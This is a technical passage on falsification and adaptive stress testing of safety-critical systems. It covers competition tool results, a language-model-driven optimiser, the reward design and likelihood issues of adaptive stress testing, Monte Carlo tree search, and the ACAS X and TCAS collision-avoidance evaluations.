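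CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the input step by step, was the most consistent tool on the transmission. It succeeded in every attempt on all ten requirements with a limit of 100 simulations. GLLMPro was faster on the two requirements that a driver can violate by applying full throttle, but much slower on the fourth-gear requirement.

The figures should be read with some caution. Ψ-TaLiRo's optimiser had 1,500 simulations for all ten transmission requirements together, which may explain why it did worse than random sampling in the last column. ATheNA's team wrote its scores after reverse-engineering the models. FlexiFal's team chose its training set size by trial and error, to keep the set small while still finding failures, and the simulation counts don't appear to include those trials. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner, partly because many tools attempted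 only some of the benchmarks.

FReaK, the strongest entrant in 2025, was also missing in 2026. According to *ARCH-COMP 2025* (2025), it found a violation of the speed limit in all ten free-format attempts, after 4.8 simulations on average, and a failure of the steam condenser every time. No entrant in 2026 reported a condenser failure. One of the synthetic models was not broken in either year by any tool that tried.

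### A language model as the optimiser

LLM-Falsifier, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' language model tool, runs inside Ψ-TaLiRo as its optimiser. At each step, a program writes a prompt containing the requirement's formula, the name and range of every control point, and the ten most recent tests with their scores. For each test, the prompt also includes the output at the control points and the moment that determined the robustness. The language model replies with one new list of numbers, which the tool simulates. The loop repeats until a test fails or the tool has run 100 simulations.

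The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with high reasoning effort and tested 21 requirements in the free format. They compared the results with random sampling and with the entrants of the 2025 competition, ranking tools by success rate and then by average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier took 14 first places, two of them tied with FReaK. It needed an average of 1.0 simulations for the speed limit, compared with 4.8 for FReaK, and 9.0 for the distances between the five cars, compared with 110.5 for FReaK.

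FReaK was more reliable than LLM-Falsifier, finding a failure in all 210 attempts across the 21 requirements, compared with 156. LLM-Falsifier was limited to fewer simulations (100), which explains some of this gap but not all of it. It violated the magnet controller's basic requirement in only one of ten attempts, although random sampling did so every time, after 38.6 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier never violated the first-gear or fourth-gear requirement.

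The paper's comparison also wrongly lists zero successes for random sampling on four requirements. *ARCH-COMP 2025* states that nobody tested random sampling on those four in the free format.

A search that uses fewer simulations is not necessarily faster. On the transmission, each step with GPT-5 mini took 81.8 seconds on average, so the approach makes sense mainly when the simulator is also slow. The researchers estimate that the whole evaluation cost about $100.

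### Reasoning or memory

Researchers published the transmission benchmark around 2015, and the competition has reused such models for years. A language model's training data may include descriptions of these benchmark models, along with inputs that make them fail. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report no test for this, but some of their results are relevant.

They ran a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, with less information in the prompt. When it received only numbered inputs and their scores, it took 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed once in ten attempts. With the signal names and the formula, it succeeded every time, taking 1.4 simulations on average. The names clearly helped, either because the model inferred that a car goes faster with more throttle or because the words prompted it to recall a known benchmark.

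A model hardly needs to have memorised the benchmark to violate the speed limit. Before its first test, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote that it needed high throttle and low brake, which takes only ordinary knowledge of driving. The results on gears also count somewhat against memorisation. Those requirements belong to the same public benchmark, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano never violated the ones for first and fourth gear, and gpt-oss-20b violated only the fourth-gear one, in one attempt out of ten. *ARCH-COMP 2025* contains instructions for violating them, taken from ATheNA's hand-written scores. For first gear, the throttle should start near 35%, drop to 0% and rise to 50%. That edition appeared in December 2025, after the release of the GPT-5 models, so it cannot have been in their training data, though similar material may have been.

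Neither explanation is needed for one of the six requirements that LLM-Falsifier violated at the first attempt, a requirement for the magnet controller. GPT-5 nano violated it in its first simulation in all ten attempts, even when the prompt contained no names and no formula. The model had nothing to reason about or recognise, so its default first guess must happen to cause a failure. Names can also make the model do worse. On one requirement for the five cars, GPT-5 nano succeeded in all ten attempts with numbered inputs but in only five when given the names and the formula.

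GLLMPro offers a partial check, since a different team built it and used the full GPT-5. It also broke the speed limit in its first simulation every time. But on the requirement in the table's last column, it averaged 316.7 simulations, while LLM-Falsifier averaged 4.7 in the free format. GLLMPro's prompt contains the scores of earlier tests but not the system's output, which may explain part of the difference. In the experiments with GPT-5 nano, adding the output cut the average for that requirement from 50.7 simulations to 14.2.

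GLLMPro was tested on the same public models, so its results cannot rule out memorisation either. Removing the signal names does not settle the question, because both reasoning and recall depend on them. A better test would use an unpublished system with meaningful signal names and failures that require a less obvious input than full throttle.

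## Adaptive stress testing as a search for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, unlike the searches described so far. Its adversary chooses the disturbances one step at a time.

### The objective

Let sₜ be the state of the simulator at step t and xₜ the disturbance at that step. The disturbance model gives p(xₜ | sₜ), the probability of that disturbance in that state. Lee and colleagues fix the starting state s₀ and look for the disturbances that

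maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to the run ending in failure after n steps.

Under this objective, the unavoidable crash with an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment still counts as a failure, but it ranks below any failure that needs less unusual behaviour.

Lee and colleagues argue that designers of such systems cannot eliminate every failure, so they need to know which ones are most likely. Preventing a failure also has a downside. Collision avoidance software could intervene earlier to guard against a pilot who suddenly dives towards another aircraft, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts. Whether earlier intervention is worthwhile depends on how often pilots dive like that.

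### The reward

Lee and colleagues treat the search for this failure as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. The model consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning algorithms try out actions and look for a way of choosing them that maximizes the expected total reward.

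In adaptive stress testing, the agent is the adversary, the states are those of the simulator and the actions are the disturbances. The system under test is part of what the adversary acts on. Lee and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, because otherwise an improbable disturbance would cost less late in a run than early in it. The reward is

- R_E, a bonus that is zero or more, if the run has ended in failure;
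- −d, where d is the miss distance, if the run has ended without failure;
- log p(x | s) at every other step.

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the total reward for a failing run is R_E plus the log of its probability. For a safe run, it is the log of the run's probability, minus the miss distance d. If no miss distance is available, the tester can replace −d with a large negative constant. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) adapts the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path, and uses a version of the reward that scores each run as a whole.

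The bonus is the same for every failure. If the failure event is any collision with a pedestrian, a bump at walking pace gets the same bonus as an impact at full speed, and the search will score the bump higher if it is more likely. A tester mainly concerned about fatal impacts has to define the failure event more narrowly.

### A five-step example

Suppose another car drives near ours for five steps. At each step it keeps its course with probability 0.9 or swerves with probability 0.1. Two swerves in a row cause a crash, which ends the run. Here are some of the possible runs:

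| Disturbances | Outcome | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep course five times | safe | 0.59 | −0.53 |
| one swerve, at step 3 | safe | 0.066 | −2.72 |
| swerves at steps 1 and 2 | crash | 0.0100 | −4.61 |
| swerves at steps 2 and 3 | crash | 0.0090 | −4.71 |
| swerves at steps 4 and 5 | crash | 0.0073 | −4.92 |

The most likely crash has a reward of R_E − 4.61, and the most likely safe run has a reward of −d − 0.53. The crash therefore has the higher reward only if R_E + d is greater than 4.08. If the sum is smaller, an adversary that maximises its reward perfectly will leave the other car on its course and never cause a crash.

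The crash must also earn more than every other safe run, and the safe runs that earn the most are often near misses. Suppose that R_E is 0, and that d is 5 when the other car never swerves and 1 when it swerves once. The crash then earns −4.61, which is more than the undisturbed run (−5.53) but less than the run with a single swerve (−3.72). R_E has to exceed 0.88 for the crash to earn the most.

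The objective also favours early failures. A crash at steps 4 and 5 needs the same two swerves as one at steps 1 and 2, but it also needs three earlier steps without a swerve, each with probability 0.9. Its probability is therefore 0.0073, compared with 0.01 for the early crash. The difference arises because the run stops at the crash, so the 0.01 covers everything that could have happened in the remaining three steps. If the run continued to step 5 with the other car staying on its course, the early crash would also have a probability of 0.0073.

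### When the reward solves the original problem

Lee and colleagues claim that maximising this reward also maximises their objective. Their derivation starts correctly, with the sum of the log probabilities plus the bonus or minus the miss distance. In the last line, they replace the sum of logarithms with the product of the probabilities and leave the other terms unchanged. They justify this by the convexity of the logarithm, but the logarithm is concave. They need it to be increasing, which would let them take the logarithm of the entire expression but not of one term in it.

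The five-step example shows that the two lines can rank the same runs differently. With R_E = 1 and d = 0, the crash scores 1.01 under the product and the undisturbed run scores 0.59, so the crash ranks higher. Under the sum of logarithms, which is the reward the adversary receives, the crash scores −3.61 and the undisturbed run scores −0.53, so the undisturbed run ranks higher.

The claim holds if the bonus is large enough, a condition that Lee and colleagues state after the derivation. If the most likely failure has a higher reward than every safe run, the run with the highest reward must be a failure. All failures receive the same bonus, so the failure with the highest reward is the most likely one. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, call the reward a softened version of the original problem because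 it replaces the constraint with a penalty, but the two versions have the same solution when the bonus is large enough.

The tester cannot calculate the smallest sufficient bonus in advance, because it depends on the probability of the failure the tester is searching for. But the tester can use any known failure to calculate a bonus that is large enough. If the search has found only the crash at steps 4 and 5, the most likely crash must have a log probability of at least −4.92. No safe run can have a log probability above −0.53, so any bonus above 4.39 is sufficient.

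In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren and colleagues avoid this calculation by giving failures a reward of zero and subtracting a very large penalty from runs that end safely, to make even a very unlikely failure score better than any safe run. For the aircraft problem, they list an infinite penalty and no miss distance, although Lee and colleagues describe using the distance at closest approach. An infinite penalty ranks failures above safe runs but gives every safe run the same score, so the search cannot learn from near misses.

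Corso and colleagues describe another objective that needs no bonus. The search minimises a score, which is an ordinary cost such as robustness for a safe run and −p(x) for a failing run. They add that subtracting a multiple of p(x) from the cost of every run may be easier to optimise. The multiple must again be chosen well, because if it is too large, a probable safe run can score better than a failure. Their restatement of the adaptive stress testing reward also needs a correction. They turn the reward into a cost to be minimised but keep the original sign of the log probability, so minimising it would favour improbable disturbances.

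A correct reward defines the best run, but the search may not find it. Lee and colleagues use a form of Monte Carlo tree search and return the highest-scoring run it has encountered. If that run is a failure, its likelihood is a lower bound on the likelihood of the most likely failure.

### What a trajectory's likelihood means

In the five-step example, 0.01 is a probability, so about one run in a hundred will begin with two swerves. When disturbances are continuous, as accelerations are, any exact sequence has probability zero, and p(x | s) is a density, which gives a probability only when multiplied by the size of a range of disturbances.

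Lee and colleagues report densities between about 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻⁴ for the near mid-air collisions they found. Each is the density of a single trajectory, so it does not measure how often near mid-air collisions occur. For example, the density is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a near mid-air collision between two aircraft that cross in altitude before their pilots respond to an alert. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated about six million encounters with a later prototype of the same software, it estimated the total probability of a near mid-air collision, across all failing trajectories, at 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 5,700.

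Lee and colleagues call the density an unnormalised measure of likelihood. Lipkis and Agogino argue that it has no meaning in either absolute or relative terms and can easily give the impression that a system is exceptionally safe. Their objection to relative comparisons is too broad. If two trajectories have the same length and starting state, and the variables stay the same, the ratio of their densities compares the probabilities of two equally small regions around them. However, this ratio does not show how much of each surrounding region leads to failure, so the kind of failure with the lower density may still occur more often.

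Comparisons between trajectories of different lengths are less reliable because they depend on the units. For example, if a pedestrian's acceleration has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared, its density at the mean is 3.99. Each undisturbed step then adds log 3.99 = 1.38 to the reward, so delaying the collision increases the total. In centimetres per second squared, the density at the mean is 0.0399, so each undisturbed step subtracts 3.22 and the total is higher if the collision happens sooner.

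The same problem affects one of the published comparisons. Lee and colleagues describe a near collision at 40 seconds, with a density of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, as more likely than one at 50 seconds, with a density of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The simulation advances in one-second steps, so the second trajectory is ten steps longer. If the unit of one component of the disturbance were ten times larger, the second density would grow 10¹⁰ times more than the first, enough to reverse the ranking. Lipkis and Agogino handle unequal lengths by padding shorter trajectories with random disturbances.

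For the crosswalk, Koren and colleagues replace the log probability with a penalty equal to the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the mean in units of standard deviation. This distance is zero for an undisturbed step and does not depend on the disturbance's units. But using it changes which failure ranks highest. Two steps at a distance of 2 have a total penalty of 4, while a single step at a distance of 3 has a penalty of 3, so the single larger disturbance ranks higher. Under a Gaussian, however, the two smaller disturbances are more likely, because log density falls by half the square of the distance, which is a total of 4 for them and 4.5 for the larger one.

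Density can also be a poor guide to what normal operation looks like. A 50-step run at the crosswalk contains 300 random numbers. If they are independent Gaussians, each one lowers the log density by half a unit on average, so an ordinary run lies about 150 below the maximum. If a collision occurs whenever one particular number is more than four standard deviations above its mean, the most likely collision run keeps the other 299 numbers at their means and lies only 8 below the maximum. That run has a far higher density than almost any run we would see in practice, yet the collision happens in only about one run in 32,000.

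A search for the highest density also tends to return a single kind of failure. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) and *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) both raise this objection, and Lipkis and Agogino add that with enough training, all the top results will be minor variations of the best one. In the five-step example, seven sequences lead to a crash, with a total probability of 3.7%, and the most likely sequence accounts for only about a quarter of that total.

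### Dependence on the disturbance model

The most likely failure depends on the disturbance model. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), testers typically base this model on real-world data or expert knowledge. The two-aircraft tests used a statistical model learned from radar data covering the whole national airspace, while the researchers who ran the crosswalk tests simply chose a Gaussian.

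The search cannot find failures that require a change in something the model holds fixed. In the aircraft tests, the sensors were free of noise and pilots always complied with the first alert after exactly five seconds, so the search could not find a near collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who took eight seconds to respond. The starting position is also fixed during each search, and the objective does not include its probability. For one near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their initial positions, or whether such positions are generally reachable.

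The tails of the distribution matter most, because failures of a mature system often require extreme disturbances. Suppose a crash can result from either one disturbance of four standard deviations or three disturbances of two standard deviations each. The table compares a Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails but the same mean and standard deviation. Each figure is the change in log density relative to a run of the same length with no disturbance.

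| Cause of the crash | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| one disturbance of 4 standard deviations | −8.0 | −5.7 |
| three disturbances of 2 standard deviations | −6.0 | −8.5 |

The three moderate disturbances are about seven times as likely as the single extreme one under the Gaussian, but the extreme one is about 17 times as likely as the three moderate ones under the Laplace distribution. A tester who chooses the wrong distribution will get the wrong answer even if the search works perfectly, and data is scarcest for extreme events.

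A model can also make extreme events too likely. In some of the near collisions in the aircraft tests, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another plane. Lee and colleagues judge these events to be even rarer than their model predicts. The simulator did not include the effect of the early warning that real pilots receive about nearby traffic, which makes such mistakes less common.

The objective also assumes that disturbances are independent over time, apart from their dependence on the current state. Real disturbances often persist. A gust may last for several steps, and a driver who has begun to swerve may continue. If the other car in the five-step example swerves again with probability 0.5 after a first swerve, the most likely crash has a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.01. A Gaussian centred on zero at every step does not model this persistence, but the tester can represent it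 by including the previous disturbance in the state.

The effect grows with the length of the run. Lipkis and Agogino use a simple model of an aircraft that drifts sideways as it approaches a runway. Its initial sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten independent gusts with a standard deviation of 0.03 push it to either side, and the landing fails if it ends up more than 1 unit from the centre line. The probability of failure is 4 × 10⁻¹³. If neighbouring gusts instead have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step, the probability rises to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 110,000 times as high. If a single gust persists through all ten steps, the probability is about 1.6 × 10⁻³. Each gust has the same distribution in all three cases, so checking the model against individual gusts would not reveal an error in the correlation between them.

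## Monte Carlo tree search and the aircraft collision avoidance tests

Lee and colleagues tested collision avoidance software that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied as a compiled program. Between time steps, the program kept an internal state that they could neither read nor save. This is a problem for a search that builds a run step by step, because the search has to return to promising points and try something different from there. They therefore used a version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, an algorithm best known for playing Go, that controls only the simulator's random numbers.

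### Seeds as actions

At each step, the adversary picks a seed instead of a disturbance. The simulator seeds its random number generator with it, draws a disturbance from the disturbance model and advances one step. The search identifies each point in a run by the list of seeds that led there. To get back to the state after the third step, it resets the simulator and applies the same three seeds again. This works only if every random draw in the simulator depends on the seed. If one component used its own random numbers, a replay could end in a different state, and the search would attribute the result to the wrong seeds.

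Large simulators often consist of many modules that each keep their own state. Setting one global seed is much easier than collecting and restoring all those states, so the method is simple to attach to existing software. However, seeds that are close in value don't produce similar disturbances. Seed 41 may make a pilot turn sharply while seed 42 leaves the aircraft on course, so the search cannot slightly adjust a disturbance that almost caused a failure and can only draw another one. The search draws seeds uniformly, so each disturbance occurs with its probability under the disturbance model. The advantage over random testing comes from returning to seeds that led to high rewards and trying new continuations from them.

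### One iteration of the search

The search stores the lists of seeds it has tried as a tree. The root is the empty list, and each branch adds one seed. For every node, the search records N, the number of times it has continued a run from there. For every seed it has tried at that node, it records the number of tries n and the average return Q, where the return is the total reward from that step to the end of the run. One iteration works as follows:

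1. Reset the simulator and start at the root.
2. Add one to N. If the node has fewer than kN^α seeds, draw a new seed at random and add it.
3. Choose the seed with the largest value of Q + c√(ln N / n) and use it to advance the simulator one step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list of seeds is one that the tree does not contain, and add it as a new node.
5. Finish the run with random seeds. This part is called the *rollout*.
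6. Update n and Q for every seed chosen in step 3.
7. If the whole run has the highest total reward so far, store its seeds.

The formula in step 3 is the *upper confidence rule*. It adds a bonus to each seed's average return, and the bonus is larger for seeds that the search has tried less often, much as the lower confidence bound in Bayesian optimisation favours inputs with uncertain scores. Lee and colleagues set c, which controls the size of the bonus, to 100. If N is 2,000, a seed A with an average return of −400 after ten tries gets a bonus of 87, for a total of −313. A seed B with an average of −450 after three tries gets a bonus of 159, for a total of −291, so the search picks B. If that run returns −500, B's average falls to −462.5 and its bonus to 138. Its total is now −325, which is lower than A's, so the search picks A next.

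Using the average has a weakness when the aim is to find a single bad run. If one seed has led to five safe runs with a return of −600 each and one failure with a return of −40, its average is −507. The rule would prefer a seed that has led to six safe runs with a return of −450 each, although only the first seed has produced a failure. Rollouts leave no record in the tree, and the best run is likely to include one, so in step 7 Lee and colleagues store that run's complete list of seeds separately so that the failure can be replayed in the simulator.

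### How far the tree reaches

The limit in step 2 is called *progressive widening*. Without it, the search would draw a new seed at every visit, because an untried seed has an unlimited bonus and there are vastly more seeds than iterations. The search would then be equivalent to direct Monte Carlo.

In the two-aircraft tests, k was 0.5, α was 0.85, and each search ran for 2,000 iterations. The rule therefore allows 0.5 × 2,000^0.85, or about 320, seeds at the root, which get about six tries each on average. The first try adds a node and completes the run at random. The other five continue from that node, where the rule allows only two seeds for the second step. Each of these gets two or three tries, which is enough for one seed at the third step, and the branch ends at about the fourth. The tree therefore determines only the first few disturbances in a run, which can last 50 steps, and random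 seeds determine the rest.

The search concentrates on the better seeds. With these settings, a first-step seed whose average return is 50 higher than a typical one gets about 20 tries instead of six. But more tries make the tree wider before they make it deeper. Even a seed with 200 tries would have about 45 successors with four or five tries each, so its branches would end at about the same depth.

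This limits the search's ability to find the most likely failure. It can pick the best of 2,000 runs, but it cannot improve the likelihood of the later steps one at a time, because it draws them at random and seldom returns to them. Lee and colleagues cite a result that this kind of tree search converges to the optimum as the number of iterations grows. For runs of 50 steps, 2,000 iterations are far from that limit, so the failures they report may be much less likely than the most likely ones.

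A few well-chosen steps at the start can still make a large difference, since what a pilot does early affects the rest of the encounter. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in their review, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, that models of aircraft encounters usually let the variables at one step influence those at the next. A turn that begins in the third second will therefore tend to continue, and the random steps that follow start from a more dangerous position.

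### Near mid-air collisions between two aircraft

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. The established system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), extrapolates the paths of both aircraft and applies a large set of hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), looks up its decisions in a table that its developers computed by optimising a trade-off between collisions and unnecessary alerts. Both issue instructions such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

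Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. Every aircraft in their simulations carried the same prototype. Before an alert, the adversary's seeds determined each pilot's acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate. After an alert, the pilot followed the vertical instruction with a five-second delay, or three seconds if it changed an earlier instruction, and the seeds still determined speed and turns. The failure event was a near mid-air collision. The researchers drew the starting positions from a distribution of realistic encounters that were likely to lead to one.

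The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters, using 200,000 simulated runs in total. For the other 82, nobody knows whether a failure was unreachable from the starting position or the search missed it.

Lee and colleagues grouped the failures by hand, and most had several causes. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an alert. One pilot received an instruction to climb, but by the time he responded, his aircraft was below the other one, and climbing brought the two together. The system reversed its instruction, but his delay in responding made the reversal too late, and the aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the run. Some other failures involved an aircraft turning at about 1.5 times the standard rate, which left less time to react. In others, a pilot manoeuvred against the instruction during the response delay before obeying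 it. ACAS X resolved most cases of this last kind, and failures generally required very aggressive flying.

### A flaw in coordination among three aircraft

Lee and colleagues also placed three aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for the centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. They drew speeds, altitudes and vertical rates uniformly from fixed ranges. With 1,000 iterations per search, they found a near mid-air collision in 25 of 100 encounters. This rate is not comparable with the 18 in 100 for two aircraft, because the starting positions came from a different, more artificial distribution and each search had half as many iterations.

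The most interesting failures came from the way the aircraft coordinate. When two aircraft are in conflict, their systems exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, each pair coordinates separately. Usually at most one aircraft receives contradictory messages, one not to climb and one not to descend. That aircraft stays level, and the others pass above and below it.

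In the failures that the search found, all three aircraft received contradictory messages. This can happen if the pairwise decisions form a circle, with the first aircraft meant to pass above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first, which is impossible. The systems then gave all three pilots the same vertical rate, and by obeying, the pilots kept getting closer without gaining any vertical separation. In one example, the near mid-air collision occurred after 38 seconds.

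When Lee and colleagues reported these cases, the ACAS X developers replied that they already knew about the problem, which both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on. Rediscovering a known flaw is less valuable to the developers than finding a new one, but it is good evidence for the method. The search found a real defect in the system's design even though the reward doesn't refer to coordination. In other failures, by contrast, a pilot flew too aggressively for any system to help.

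Other three-aircraft failures may have no remedy. In one, an aircraft had another below it and a third descending from above. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether any satisfactory way out existed.

### The comparison with direct Monte Carlo

Lee and colleagues also compared tree search on two-aircraft encounters with direct Monte Carlo, which simulated complete random runs and kept the one with the highest reward. Tree search does extra calculation between simulations, so they gave both methods the same time on a laptop instead of the same number of runs. Across 100 encounters, tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit increased, while direct Monte Carlo found none at any limit they tried.

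The result shows that guidance helps a great deal on this problem, but the comparison includes no other guided method. Simulated annealing or the cross-entropy method might have done as well or better with the same reward.

### Differential stress testing

An engineer replacing a system also wants to know where the new one is worse. *Differential adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely trajectory on which one system fails but a baseline does not.

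Differential adaptive stress testing runs two copies of the simulator in parallel, one with the system under test and the other with the baseline. The adversary sends the same seed to both at every step. As long as the two systems behave alike, the simulators remain in the same state and draw the same disturbances. Once one system issues an alert that the other does not, the aircraft follow different paths, and the same seed may produce different disturbances in the two copies. A difference in outcome may then be due partly to the pilots as well as to the alert.

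The pair of simulators accepts seeds and returns a reward like a single simulator, so the search algorithm needs no changes. If the system under test fails, the reward increases by the bonus R_E; otherwise it decreases by that system's miss distance. The signs are reversed for the baseline, whose failure reduces the reward by R_E and whose miss distance is added if it stays safe. The reward also adds the log probabilities of the disturbances in both simulators.

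If the bonus R_E is too small, this search can favor encounters in which neither system comes close to a collision. For example, if R_E is 0 and the probabilities are ignored, the reward is 600 when the system under test has a near mid-air collision and the baseline's aircraft miss each other by 600 feet. The reward rises to 2,000 when the aircraft miss by 1,000 feet under the system under test and by 3,000 feet under the baseline. The bonus has to be large enough to prevent this, although *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* notes that testers generally set it to zero.

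Lee and colleagues compared a later ACAS X prototype with the current version of TCAS. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with 3,000 iterations each and kept the ten trajectories with the highest reward from each search. They then swapped the roles of the two systems and repeated the experiment.

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories returned | 27,000 | 27,000 |
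| Trajectories with a near mid-air collision | 28 | 39 |
| Encounters that produced them | 10 | 22 |

Many of the ACAS X failures involved aircraft climbing or descending very fast. In one, both aircraft were moving towards each other's altitude at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both pilots to level off, but they could not do so in time and the aircraft crossed in altitude. It then strengthened its original instructions, which sent the aircraft back towards each other. In the TCAS simulation of the same encounter, there was no alert and the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when vertical speeds are high. On one set of about 293,000 encounters, it issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS.

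TCAS had more trouble with reversals. In one encounter, it instructed the pilots to cross in altitude but reversed the instruction shortly before they crossed, so they turned back towards each other afterwards. In another, alerts and delayed responses made the aircraft cross three times, with a near mid-air collision at the third. This may be partly because each system has to estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitudes rounded to 25 feet. ACAS X uses a more sophisticated filter for this, with less error and delay.

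### Why these numbers are not failure rates

ACAS X failed where TCAS succeeded in 28 of the 27,000 trajectories, or about one in 1,000, but the proportion could be far smaller in normal operation. The 27,000 trajectories are the best-scoring results of roughly eight million simulated pairs of runs, which an adversary steered towards such failures. A different number of iterations or a different bonus would also change the count, even if the aircraft and software stayed the same.

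The trajectories are not independent either. Ten trajectories from one search may share their first seeds and end in nearly the same failure, so a single weakness can produce several entries in the table. TCAS has 1.4 times as many failing trajectories as ACAS X but 2.2 times as many failing encounters, and the second ratio is based on only 32 encounters. If each of these had been equally likely to count against either system, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about once in 20 experiments.

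Both counts also exclude encounters in which the two systems fail together. A system's overall failure rate includes those encounters, so differential tests could not measure it even if the trajectories were random.

Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that direct Monte Carlo simulations favored the same system. This is reasonable, but rates should come from those simulations. On MIT Lincoln Laboratory's set of about six million encounters, a near mid-air collision was 20% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS. The reductions on two other sets were 17% and 54%, so the size of the advantage depends on the encounters even when it is measured properly.

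In September 2018, RTCA, the US organisation that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the certification case, though these results were one part of a much larger body of evidence. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers of the airliner version also flew 279 scripted encounters in two flight tests and then evaluated the system for nine months on flights across the United States.

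### Tree search for falsification

Tree search can also look for any violation of a requirement, without a disturbance model. Unlike a numerical optimiser that changes the whole input signal at once, it can use the order of events. This matters because a good second half of the signal may be useless without the right first half. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) describes a simple way for an optimiser to use this order too, by building up the input one time interval at a time.

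*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) combines this idea with tree search. For the automatic transmission, the method divides the throttle range into three intervals and the brake range into five, which gives 15 regions. The tree search chooses a region for each of five time intervals, and an optimiser such as CMA-ES looks for the best exact values within those regions. Each node keeps the lowest robustness found below it, not an average, so one promising run is enough to make the search try that node again.

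The extra exploration helps most with failures that require a particular order of events. One requirement fails only if the car exceeds 100 during the first 29 seconds and then slows to 65 or less in the last second. Breach, using CMA-ES alone, found a violation in four of ten attempts, while CMA-ES with tree search succeeded in seven. For a sudden drop in engine speed right after a peak, tree search raised the number of successes from three in ten attempts to nine in ten. Random sampling found neither failure.

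However, successful attempts on the first of those requirements took longer with the tree, averaging 787 seconds compared with 209 without it. On a fuel control requirement, random sampling succeeded in all ten attempts, compared with seven for the tree and three for CMA-ES alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no single algorithm works equally well on every problem, and that their algorithm's performance depends considerably on its settings.

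FalStar, a tool from an overlapping group, replaces the optimiser with a search that starts with very simple inputs. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards, 2018) calls the algorithm a "Las Vegas tree search". The algorithm builds an input from segments with constant throttle and brake, and it sorts the possible segments into levels. Level 0 contains only the extremes, with the throttle at 0 or 100 and the brake at 0 or 325. Higher levels add intermediate values and may use shorter segments.

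At each node, the algorithm first chooses a level at random. Each level starts with half the weight of the one before, and its weight falls as the search rules out its segments. The algorithm then chooses with equal probability among four options: a new segment, any segment it has already tried, the one with the lowest robustness so far, or the one whose continuations have reached the lowest robustness. If the first part of a run rules out a violation, the algorithm abandons the run and starts again.

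With the six levels in the transmission tests, level 0 has a 51% chance of being chosen at the start and contains four combinations, so about one first segment in eight is full throttle with no brake, the input needed to break the speed limit. The next table gives the number of successes in 50 attempts, each limited to 300 simulations, with the average number of simulations in successful attempts in brackets.

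| Requirement | Random sampling | Breach with CMA-ES | FalStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 30 seconds | 43 (106.6) | 50 (39.7) | 50 (8.5) |
| Speed above 30 in third gear | 50 (41.0) | 50 (13.2) | 50 (33.4) |
| Speed above 40 in fourth gear | 49 (67.0) | 6 (17.8) | 50 (23.4) |
| Speed not held between 50 and 60 after 10 seconds | 19 (151.1) | 50 (145.2) | 50 (86.3) |
| Fuel mixture settles after a throttle change | 15 (129.1) | 41 (121.0) | 50 (3.9) |

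FalStar succeeded in every attempt, including on two further requirements. CMA-ES probably did badly on the fourth-gear requirement because the robustness is flat until the car reaches that gear, which seldom happened by chance.

The advantage is largest on the fuel mixture, probably because the requirement applies only after the throttle moves between a low value and a high one, and level 0 contains only the lowest and highest values. Ernst and colleagues suggest that many falsification problems similarly have many failing inputs that a coarse search can find. Their results are weaker evidence about systems in which failures are rare and need precise inputs.

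### Flight planning software and small drones

Adaptive stress testing has since spread to other aviation software. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, engineers from GE Aviation and researchers from Stanford and NASA used it on a component that predicts an aircraft's path from a flight plan. Unlike a collision avoidance system, which reacts to events, this component receives the complete plan, with its waypoints and winds, and calculates the whole path at once.

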